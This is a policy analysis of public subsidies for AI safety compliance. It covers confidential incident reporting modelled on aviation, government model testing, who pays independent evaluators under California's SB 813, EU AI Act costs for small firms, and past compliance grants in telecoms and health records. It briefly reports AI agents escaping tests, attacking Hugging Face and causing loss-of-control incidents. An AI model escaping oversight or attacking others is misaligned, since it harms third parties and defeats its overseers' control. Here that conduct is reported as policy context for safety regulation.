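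| Penalty for hiding rises to $12.1 million | $3.02 million | $3.02 million | Barely |

Leniency is not enough to get the developer to report, because the state controls only a third of the losses the developer fears. A large payment would work but is hard to defend. Most of the $3 million is money owed to victims or the state, or business that moves to competitors, so the state would be reimbursing the developer for the consequences of its own accident. The only real resources the report uses are $20,000 of staff time.

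Keeping incident reports confidential costs taxpayers almost nothing, but it works by withholding information from customers and victims, who are among the people the reports should help. Victims who never learn what happened cannot sue, so the developer avoids a cost it would bear under the polluter-pays principle. Confidentiality is easier to defend for near-misses, where no one has been harmed yet and the useful part is the technical lesson.

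### The aviation model

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore agreed to pay NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the scheme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976.

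Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send NASA reports of anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter for details, and then remove the names. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish the other reports in a newsletter and a searchable database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot filed a report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other violation in the past five years.

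The system has received more than 2 million reports and now takes in roughly 100,000 a year. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine, which was looking for models that hospitals could copy, put the system's budget at about $2 million for some 30,000 reports a year, or less than $70 each. None of that money went to the pilots, who report because it protects their licences and, presumably, because safer flying benefits them too. In an earlier example, a state bought near-miss logs for $300,000 a year per developer. Buying them from five developers would cost $1.5 million a year, not including the cost of reading them.

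Aviation also handles accidents and near-misses separately. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, and the confidential system gives no immunity for them. An equivalent for AI would leave SB 53's reporting duty as it is and add a voluntary, confidential channel for incidents below its threshold, such as an agent escaping a test without hurting anyone. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) takes a similar approach, naming structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers as possible near-term fixes.

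The comparison with aviation is weakest on anonymity. Among thousands of flights a day, a report without names could concern almost anyone, but only a few companies train frontier models. A report of 700 escaped agents would identify the company even after careful editing. The scheme would work much better for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents, since their mistakes are similar. It would also help to have individuals file the reports, as they do in aviation. An engineer who saw an agent escape has little to lose from the company's bad publicity, though she may have a confidentiality agreement that the state would have to override.

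Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. A rise in reports of escaped agents might mean more escapes or more trust in the reporting system. The state would still need mandatory reports to count accidents.

### Public testing as a subsidy in kind

Governments already give developers expensive safety testing for free. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, and all five major American developers had agreed to give it access before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation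 and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

These agreements are voluntary and no federal law requires the tests, so the tests are not in themselves compliance subsidies. They become compliance subsidies if a developer uses the results to meet a duty elsewhere, for instance as the outside testing it promised in its California framework or as part of its evaluations under the EU's AI Act. The sum is modest. If the centre had spent its entire present budget for two years on those 40 assessments, each would have cost $500,000. The centre also does other work, so the true figure is probably lower.

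In return, the public also gets US government access to unreleased models. No law required the companies to give this access, so even a judge who applied Arizona's rule on pre-existing duties could count it as consideration. The exchange would be harder to justify if the law made access compulsory, because the developer would then be giving only what it already had to provide.

How much the wider public benefits depends on publication. In June 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and it still wasn't publishing in November. The government can still use what it learns, but rival developers, independent researchers and customers get none of the results, so the service now produces much less of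 a public good at the same cost.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the government's test of hacking ability stops adversaries from working out which attacks it can detect. She objects that smaller companies and academics can't learn where the threshold lies or how consistently officials apply it. A detailed test for biological weapons is dangerous to publish for much the same reason, and sharing it only with vetted developers would limit who benefits, making it more like the satellite network than the climate. The government could still publish whether each model passed, as it publishes the results of car crash tests.

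It is hard to say whether public testing is worth its cost, because nobody knows how many accidents it prevents. A break-even calculation can instead estimate how much harm a programme would have to prevent to justify its cost. A RAND report of October 2025 applied this method to AI risks in general, and in March 2026 RAND researchers used it to examine a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI, under a range of assumptions about risks and costs.

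If each dollar of tax raised causes a loss of 30 cents, the American testing centre costs society $13 million a year. To justify that, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 1.3 percentage points. The British testing institute, with a budget of roughly $80 million a year, costs society $104 million and would have to prevent such an accident about once a decade. For a $100 billion disaster, the two bodies would have to reduce the yearly risk by only about 0.01 and 0.1 of a percentage point. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects many accidents of moderate size, whose costs could add up to a large share of what AI is worth. Testing for weapons-related abilities would catch few of those, so the case for the two bodies rests mainly on rare, very large disasters.

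### Who pays the evaluator

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free, and that METR conducted it using an OpenAI model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Readers who distrust OpenAI therefore have reason to discount the findings, although its support doesn't show that they were wrong.

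If California had given METR $400,000 to buy the same credits, taxpayers would have been paying OpenAI, the company under investigation. A grant would have made METR more independent if it had spent the money on another company's model. For work that needs OpenAI's own models, such as reproducing what the agents did, the state could require OpenAI to provide access at its own expense, just as restaurants must let health inspectors into their kitchens for free. Public money could then pay the investigators' salaries.

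At $400,000 each, funding inquiries into all of the roughly 80 loss-of-control incidents in California's complaint would cost about $32 million in credits alone. That is more than three times the American testing centre's annual budget.

Public funding makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer, but it can expose the evaluator to pressure from politicians who favour or dislike that developer. The White House pushed out one director of the American centre after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. In November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the government might soften findings to please the industry.

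California has chosen private payment with conditions. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The law creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria and the procedures for withdrawing a designation. The statute sets no date by which any verifier must be in place, although Stan described 1 January 2028 as a deadline for certifying them.

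In drawing up its criteria, the agency must consider whether a verifier is independent. A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and it must report changes in its funding every year. An evaluator that cannot work without free credits from the developer might not meet the rule on operations, although the agency has yet to interpret it. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive.

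SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and it appropriates no money. Developers still have a private reason to pay for an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This benefit to the company weakens the argument for a public contribution.

The law lets the developer choose and pay its verifier, and evidence from another field suggests that this is a serious weakness. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random,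 paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants then cut their pollution.

Random assignment would probably achieve less for AI audits, because judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke and the few expert evaluators may all hope for work from the same few developers. But the experiment suggests that independence depends on who selects the auditor and controls the fee. Developers could pay into the common pool. Illinois, for example, could collect the assumed $1 million audit fee from each large developer and assign the auditors itself, at little cost to taxpayers beyond administration.

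### Funding shared tools and leaving each firm its own bill

A strong objection to compliance grants is that, if the public benefit comes mostly from things everyone can use, a state could fund those and let each company pay for its own compliance. Some governments already fund shared tools. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free to everyone. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the slow pace of AI safety testing is a market failure that federal money could correct, since charitable funding is too limited. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* makes the more general argument that firms underinvest in research because they capture only part of its value.

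ARI cites the National Institutes of Health, whose funding increased the number of biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. This is encouraging evidence of additionality, but a patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention. A government that funds safety tests should require the results to be published free of charge, or at least shared free with vetted developers where publication would be dangerous.

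In the example of the five developers, spending $3 million of public money on the shared tests costs society $3.9 million and saves the developers $6 million. If the state instead gives each developer $600,000 towards its own testing, it spends the same amount and probably gets five sets of rough tests that the developers would have run anyway. Shared tests also raise fewer legal problems. Nobody is paid to meet a duty they already have, and in the EU a tool that any company can use is much less likely to count as State aid than a grant to selected companies.

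The shared tests are still a subsidy because they save each developer $1.2 million on work that the law may require. The developers could pay for the tests themselves, since they gain more than the tests cost. A levy of $600,000 each, similar to New York's charge for its AI office, would cover the tests, leave every developer better off and spare taxpayers the $3.9 million. The state would make all five companies contribute, which they cannot do themselves when each waits for the others. General taxation is easier to justify for the benefits to others, such as university researchers and start-ups that could never have built the tests.

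Shared tools don't replace everything. Only the developer knows what happened inside its own systems, so no public laboratory can write its incident report. Published tests become less reliable as their questions end up in training data, because a model can score well by having seen the answers, so someone has to keep paying for new tests. Free software still needs engineers and computing time, which a frontier developer has in abundance and a company with six employees may not have at all.

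## Small firms and the ability to pay

From December 2027, a six-person company that sells software for sorting job applications in the EU will have much the same duties as a multinational selling the same product, because the AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk whoever makes it. The multinational already has a compliance department, while the small company may have to choose between hiring a compliance officer and hiring a programmer. People who want public money for small firms argue that this is unfair and that a rule only big companies can afford to follow protects those companies from new competitors.

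### How a fixed cost falls on different firms

Renda and colleagues estimate that a firm starting from nothing would spend €550,000 to €687,000 on a quality management system over five years, or €110,000 to €137,400 a year. Much of that cost doesn't depend on the firm's sales. The table shows the burden if every firm paid the same amount.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, lower estimate | Share of revenue, higher estimate |
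|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | 22% | 27% |
| €2 million | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| €10 million | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| €50 million | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| €1 billion | 0.011% | 0.014% |

A billion-euro company would need a more elaborate system, but even if it spent ten times as much, it would pay only about 0.1 per cent of its revenue. It could also spread the cost over its products. With twenty high-risk systems, €110,000 comes to €5,500 each.

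A start-up has to pay for its quality system before it has any sales. Setting up the system and running it for a year costs at least €264,400. If the founders have raised €1.2 million and spend €60,000 a month, their money lasts twenty months, and the quality system shortens that by more than four months.

A fixed cost can also reduce the number of competitors. Suppose the recruitment software market yields €2 million a year in gross profit, which the firms share equally, and each firm has fixed costs of €200,000. Ten firms can survive, each breaking even. If compliance adds €110,000 to each firm's costs, only six can. Each survivor takes in €333,000 and is about €23,000 a year better off than before the law. If the state refunds half the compliance cost, the market supports seven firms, so the state pays €385,000 a year to keep one extra competitor. The model is crude, since fewer firms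 would probably charge more and real firms are not equal, but it shows that a partial grant can cost a lot and restore little competition. An extra competitor also adds risk, and it may not pay for that risk, as Spulber found for pollution.

The estimates may be too high for a typical firm. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) roughly estimates that the high-risk rules affect about 7,000 small and medium-sized developers, excluding the very smallest. If all of them had to build quality systems from scratch, those systems alone would cost at least €3.85 billion over five years. Yet the document puts the cost for all providers, including verification, at no more than €600 million a year, or €3 billion over five years. Either one of the estimates is wrong or many firms already have a quality system they can adapt.

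A heavy cost is also different from an inability to pay. If a product will eventually earn enough to cover its compliance costs, the company can usually borrow or sell shares. If customers will never pay what it costs to make the product safely, the polluter-pays principle implies that nobody should sell it. The remaining case is a company with a good product but no track record to show lenders that it is good and no collateral to offer them. A public loan suits that company better than a grant. Even if three in ten borrowers never repaid, lending €264,400 to each firm would cost the state about €79,000 per firm, before interest and administration.

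### What the EU offers

The EU defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. *Article 62*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires member states to offer SMEs training, advice and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, and requires the AI Office to provide standard templates. Assessors must also charge smaller firms lower fees for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules before it goes on sale. The article provides no public money to make up the difference. If an assessor charges a small firm €3,000 and a large one €7,500, the large firm is probably covering part of the small firm's cost.

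Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, SMEs can use the sandboxes free of charge, although authorities may recover "exceptional costs". The sandboxes are meant to help firms prepare for the conformity assessment, but they are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline for each member state to have one running. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. If a country only just meets the new deadline, its recruitment software companies will have four months to use the sandbox before their duties begin.

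Much of the other money that the EU offers small firms is for using AI rather than complying with the Act. A bakery that gets a grant to try stock-forecasting software has no obligation to carry out a safety assessment, so the objection to paying firms for what they already owe does not apply. Such grants may even increase the need for compliance help, because they put more AI systems into use. The EU's more than 200 European Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that advise companies on technology, mostly support the use of AI. According to the European Commission's *Enhancing opportunities for European startups and SMEs*, they let firms test technology before investing, train staff, and help firms find finance and partners. The EU has allocated €272.2 million to the hubs for 2025 to 2027.

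Headline funding figures often combine compliance support with other spending. The European Commission's *Commission invests €140 million to deploy key digital technologies* (2025) announced a single €55 million item that covered regulatory compliance as well as generative AI for public offices and food production. In April 2026 the Commission opened calls worth another €63.2 million under the Digital Europe Programme, its fund for spreading digital technology. The start-up news site 150sec told founders that successful applicants could shift their compliance costs onto the state.

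The European Commission's *Commission makes €63.2 million available to support AI innovation in health* (2026) lists only €8.5 million, about 13 per cent of the total, for compliance with EU rules. The rest is for digital health and child safety online (€24.4 million), digital skills (€12.5 million), AI that reads medical images (€9 million), research on online information (€6 million) and smaller items (€2.8 million). The European Commission's *Call for Proposals* (2026) sets the terms for the compliance funding and describes three or four pilot projects to automate the reports that companies send to regulators. Its example is environmental law, and its description of the projects does not mention the AI Act.

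The conditions are hard for a small company to meet. Only consortia can apply, the grant covers half the cost, and the resulting software must be open source. With three projects, each consortium would receive about €2.8 million and have to raise the same amount itself. For this call, the Commission also dropped its usual scoring criterion on whether a project overcomes a lack of market finance, so ability to pay earns an applicant no points. Applying is also a fixed cost, with a proposal of up to 70 pages. The Commission expects to sign the grants in May or June 2027, which leaves little time for the pilots to help anyone before December.

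An earlier call came closer to helping small firms comply with the Act. Ideal-ist's *EU AI Innovation Accelerator preparatory action* reproduces the text of this 2024 call, which provided €6 million for free tools to help companies work out their system's risk category and check its conformity themselves, and for personal legal and technical advice to SMEs and public bodies short of resources. Spread over 7,000 firms, €6 million is about €860 each. Subsidising half of all providers' costs would cost between €100 million and €300 million a year on the Commission's figures.

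### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers safety, transparency and "high-impact" uses of AI, with fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000 (Park, 2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT is generally holding off on fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. Meanwhile, the ministry runs a free help desk and publishes guidelines. Digital Today reported that more than 300 people attended its first two briefings for companies and about 9,000 watched online.

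The ministry has also promised start-ups and small firms consulting and financial support, an official told Asia Business Daily. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that this support would cover safety and trustworthiness certification. The ministry does not seem to have specified an amount. Article 30 of the Act, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, provides for such support. Because certification is voluntary, money for it would mostly fall outside the definition of a compliance subsidy, although certification would make a company's legal duties easier to meet.

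ITIF, a Washington think tank that often opposes technology regulation, objects in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the Korean law favours small firms so much that it may keep companies from reaching the scale Korea needs to compete abroad. A company that would lose its grant by hiring a 250th employee does have a reason to stop at 249. Reducing help gradually as a firm grows would weaken that incentive.

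Singapore relies on voluntary testing. The AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) run a sandbox for companies that build or deploy generative AI applications, but not for developers of the underlying models. The sandbox gives participants guidance on what to test and introduces them to specialist testers. The tests check for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and vulnerability to malicious instructions. In a pilot in early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 companies with 16 testers, and GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* put the total at 30 applications from 14 sectors. The clearest grant terms are for AI adoption, where IMDA pays up to half the cost of a three-month trial of a generative AI product in a scheme for more than 300 SMEs.

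Singapore does not require these tests, so helping companies with them does not subsidize something they are already obliged to do. The companies that volunteer also help show testers what a sensible standard would look like, but careless companies can choose not to take part.

### Exemptions, delays and free templates

A government can spare small firms compliance costs without subsidies. The simplest way is to exempt firms below a revenue threshold, such as the $500 million above which SB 53 requires a safety framework. A threshold costs taxpayers nothing, but a firm's costs jump when it crosses it. The hypothetical developer with $2 million of setup costs and $5 million of yearly costs would have to spend $7 million in the first year after growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue. A company of that size would hardly stop growing to avoid this. A jump at €2 million in revenue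 would be more serious, because the quality system would take at least 5.5 per cent of the firm's revenue.

The EU has mostly chosen lighter duties over exemptions. In *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), the technology trade association ACT criticises the high-risk duties as out of proportion for small firms and welcomes the July amendment. Several concessions now extend to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover. Small mid-caps and SMEs can submit technical documentation on a shorter form. SMEs may also simplify parts of their quality system, unless they have partner or linked companies. A start-up usually loses this option if a large company owns a quarter of its shares, which makes sense because the large company can help pay. The amendment still requires every provider to keep the "degree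 of rigour" the Act demands.

The savings from the shorter form are small. The Commission's staff put them at about €2,000 for each system a small mid-cap makes, and at €2.5 million a year for 1,250 companies. The figure of 1,250 looks like a mistake. The staff started from 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41 per cent use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the Act affects a tenth of the developers. Those assumptions give about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million.

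Longer deadlines save far more. The staff estimated that applying the high-risk rules before technical standards were ready would have cost providers an extra €68 million to €204 million a year. The estimate comes from a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents gave no figure, and the calculation apparently counts them as expecting no increase. Nearly half of those surveyed had more than 750 employees, so the estimate is weak evidence about small firms.

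A delay also weakens public protection after the new deadline passes. Under the amendment, a high-risk system on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new units. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, although software intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

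Free templates and tools seem the best value for routine paperwork. A set of forms that cost €1 million to develop would save firms €7 million if 7,000 of them each saved €1,000. But templates can't test a product, and a firm can fill one in without learning much about its own system.

### Whether small firms are less dangerous

A common objection to this special treatment is that risk does not shrink with the size of the firm. The number of people a system affects is a better guide to its danger than the size of the company that built it. The six-person company's software might screen 500,000 applicants a year for hundreds of employers. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, 5,000 people lose a fair chance at a job. A bank with 5,000 employees that screens 20,000 applicants with its own software would wrongly reject 200 at the same error rate.

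Small firms can be more dangerous than large ones because they have less to lose. Suppose a product has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing €10 million of harm, and a €110,000 quality system would remove the risk. The expected harm is €200,000 a year, so the system is worth buying. But a firm with €1 million in assets can't pay more than that in compensation, so its own expected loss is only €20,000 a year and it has little reason to buy the system. This problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986, is a strong reason to impose safety duties on small firms in particular.

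The AI Act's fines make the problem worse. Large companies face the same maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties as model developers face for breaching theirs. For SMEs, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, and the July amendment extended this to small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000 for ignoring a duty that costs it €110,000 a year. The maximum fine exceeds the yearly cost only when turnover is above about €3.7 million. The authorities can also take a product off the market, which probably deters a small company much more than the fine.

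This objection counts most against exemptions and low fines, since both remove protection where it may matter most. It is much weaker against subsidies, because a subsidised firm still has to meet the full duty. If a legislature is determined to relieve small firms of the cost, paying part of it is safer for the public than excusing them from the duty. The subsidy should cover only expensive duties, such as testing and quality systems, because almost any firm can afford an incident report that takes a few days to write.

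### Developers with billions in revenue

None of these arguments applies to the largest developers. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The $5 million a year in compliance costs assumed earlier would be 0.01 per cent of that. Even if mandatory testing made compliance a hundred times more expensive, it would cost OpenAI 1 per cent of its revenue.

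The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. A company can run at a loss and still pay its bills as long as investors cover the gap, and OpenAI's investors do so because they expect to profit from its growth. If the state paid OpenAI's compliance costs, the quarterly loss would shrink by about $1.25 million, or 0.01 per cent. OpenAI would be no more able to comply than before, and taxpayers would in effect be helping to fund its growth.

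Revenue is also a poor measure of smaller frontier developers' ability to pay. A model large enough to fall under SB 53 is expensive to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the law's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Newer chips may do it for much less, but a company that can raise even $40 million to train one model can pay for the few duties that SB 53 places on smaller developers. A state that wanted to measure need should look at a developer's cash and its spending on computing power before its sales.

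Inability to pay could become a real reason for a subsidy only if a large developer were about to fail. If its investors stopped funding it and it went bankrupt, it might still hold the weights of a dangerous model and have no money to guard them. The public would then have an urgent interest in paying for security. But a grant to the company would partly rescue its owners and creditors, so the state would do better to pay for security directly, or take custody of the weights, and recover the cost from the sale of the company's assets.

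## Cases where governments paid firms to obey a new rule

Large companies have received compliance subsidies even when they could easily afford to obey. In 2016 the Australian government awarded Telstra, the country's biggest telephone company, almost A$40 million to help it meet a new duty to store data about its customers' communications. In the United States, the FBI spent about $450 million on software that telephone companies needed to comply with a wiretapping law. The police wanted the data and the wiretaps, and the companies had little use for either. These programmes provide fairly good evidence of how firms behave once a government has agreed to pay, but most provide little evidence of how firms would have behaved without the subsidy.

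### Duties that wait for the money

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), an American law, requires telephone carriers to make sure that police can still carry out authorised wiretaps as networks change. Carriers generally had to pay for compliance on equipment they installed after 1 January 1995. Under the U.S. Code, a carrier cannot be ordered to modify older equipment unless the Attorney General has agreed to pay all the reasonable costs or the carrier has replaced or significantly upgraded the equipment.

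Congress provided almost $500 million to help carriers comply with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. The FBI expected better prices if it bought software licences in bulk from manufacturers such as Nortel, Lucent and Motorola than if it reimbursed each carrier. Carriers could then install the software free of charge on both old and new switches, the computers that connect calls. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reports that the licences cost $451.7 million. The FBI spent only $7.5 million on having carriers install, activate and test the software, and Congress took back the remaining $40.3 million.

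The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) gives the FBI's estimate that carriers had activated the software on only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches after ten years. Five landline carriers told the auditors that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied with the law, but only 1,624 (39 per cent) of their 4,135 older ones did. One carrier had not activated the software on any of its 1,900 older switches. The carriers with noncompliant switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay them for the work.

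The software was free for both groups of switches, but the carriers were already required to make the newer ones comply. The gap suggests that this duty did much more than the free software to get switches activated. The promise of payment may even have slowed carriers down, since a carrier that activated an old switch at its own expense would have given up the money. However, the carriers reported these figures themselves, and newer switches may be easier to upgrade. The auditors also blamed most of the landline delay on years of argument over technical standards, but those arguments held up work on new switches too, so they can't easily explain why the old ones lagged so far behind.

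Nobody could check the numbers properly because CALEA did not require carriers to prove that they complied. The auditors also could not say whether $452 million was a reasonable price, because the manufacturers refused to hand over adequate cost data. A state that paid for AI audits could have the same trouble, because only a few firms can audit a frontier model.

CALEA avoids the objection behind Arizona's Gilmore rule. A carrier with an old switch had no existing duty to modify it, so the FBI's money could pay for new work. Congress did not need this argument, but a state with a gift clause could copy the design. The public, however, gets no protection until the legislature funds the work. The exemption for old telephone switches left a large gap because switches last for decades. The gap would be smaller in AI, where developers replace their models much more often.

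A shortage of money also slowed the removal of Chinese equipment from American networks. Officials regard Huawei and ZTE equipment as a national security threat, and carriers that receive certain federal telephone subsidies must remove it. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses smaller carriers for the reasonable cost of removing, replacing and disposing of it. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. The agency could cover only about 39.5 per cent of the approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*.

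Carriers reported for years that the shortfall was holding up the work. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the agency then raised the allocation for carriers with no more than two million customers to 100 per cent of their approved estimates. It repaid the loan after a June 2026 radio spectrum auction brought in $3.57 billion in winning bids. The money did not have to come from Congress's ordinary budget, but the auction proceeds were still public money that could have been spent on something else.

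Most of these carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by mid-June they had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 per cent. For most of the rest, carriers had received extensions after showing that the delay was not their fault. About 35 per cent of the carriers that filed updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, and smaller shares blamed bad weather, slow permits or a lack of workers.

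Equipment that Congress considered dangerous enough to remove was therefore still running in American networks more than six years after the date on the act. An order without money might not have been faster, since a rural carrier with a few thousand customers could have closed instead of complying. Large frontier developers, by contrast, could pay to comply at once, so if a legislature delayed their safety duty until it had funded them, the public would bear the risk in the meantime for no good reason.

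### Estimating the bill

Australia's data retention law of 2015 requires telephone and internet companies to keep certain records of their customers' communications for two years, so that police and intelligence agencies can use them. The government promised to pay a "reasonable portion" of the cost and later settled on half. The money was a one-off contribution to existing companies' initial investment, and they had to meet the running costs themselves. The government excluded newcomers because it expected them to plan for the rule from the start. Barker and Murphy, researchers for the Australian parliament, cite a government estimate of A$738 million for the scheme's total cost over its first ten years, about six times what the grants eventually paid.

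To work out how much half of the cost would be, the government hired the accounting firm PwC, which in February 2015 put the initial cost at between A$189 million and A$319 million. The government took half of the mid-point and, after allowing for inflation, budgeted A$128.4 million for grants. A year later the 180 eligible applicants estimated their costs at only A$198.5 million in total. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Data Retention Industry Grants Program* found that the Attorney-General's Department left the budget unchanged and told PwC to finalise an older draft of its report that did not use the new figures. The grants therefore covered 65 per cent of what the companies expected to spend. The companies ended up spending about A$155 million, which raised the public share to 79 per cent.

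The department had tried not to rely on the companies' estimates. It asked PwC to score each applicant on its size and the typical cost for a company of its kind, and to divide the budget according to the scores. Under this method, one company that expected to spend A$5,625 would have received A$505,970, and 88 per cent of applicants would have received more than their estimated costs. The department therefore capped each grant at 80 per cent of the applicant's own estimate and gave the money this freed to the 19 applicants still below the cap. Seventeen of them then reached the cap too, so the companies' estimates determined the size of almost every grant.

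Each grant was also a fixed sum, which rewarded companies that had overestimated their costs. One company expected to spend A$61.4 million and received A$28.8 million, or 47 per cent. It then reported spending only A$29.9 million, so the public paid 96 per cent. The A$28.8 million matches the grant to Vodafone Hutchison listed in CIO Australia's *Biggest telcos to receive millions of dollars to deal with data retention*. Grants covered all the costs of another 26 companies, although the guidelines had ruled that out. Overestimates came to A$43.3 million and underestimates to only A$3 million. The companies had never done this work before, so the difference doesn't prove dishonesty, but a firm has no reason to estimate low when its grant depends on the estimate.

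The auditors recommended paying a fixed percentage of actual spending, up to a limit. The same approach would work for AI. Suppose a state pledges 40 per cent of the cost of an Illinois audit, the developer estimates that cost at $1 million, and the firm doing the audit charges $600,000. A fixed grant based on the estimate would be $400,000, two-thirds of the bill, whereas 40 per cent of the actual bill would be $240,000.

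When the FCC reimburses firms for replacing Chinese equipment, its staff compare claims with invoices and a catalogue of typical prices. They report that less than 0.1 per cent of payments were improper. Checking claims takes a lot of work, since the agency had received 57,743 of them by the end of May 2026. A state that helped pay for one audit a year for each of a few developers would have far fewer invoices to check.

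A parliamentary committee had asked the Australian government to support smaller companies that might not have the cash to comply. The scoring formula favoured small firms, but Telstra, Vodafone Hutchison and Optus still received 65 per cent of the grant money. Some companies received their first payment after the transition ended in April 2017, so the government was reimbursing them for work the law already required. The auditors also found that officials relied heavily on the companies' own statements. In 2018, after the government had paid out A$122.7 million, there was still too little evidence that the recipients were meeting their obligations or that police could get the data they needed.

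### What the money changed

Better evidence of additionality comes from American hospitals. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered them payments for using electronic health records in approved ways. Hospitals had no legal duty to take part, but from 2015 the government reduced payments from Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, to those that refused. According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations*, 98 per cent of hospitals joined and received $21.8 billion over the life of the programme, and office-based doctors and other providers received another $16.2 billion.

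Only short-term acute care hospitals could get the hospital payments, so researchers could compare them with ineligible hospitals. In a 2017 *Health Affairs* paper, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha measured how fast the share of hospitals with electronic records rose before and after the payments began. Their sample included 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

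| Hospitals | Average yearly rise, 2008–10 | Average yearly rise, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

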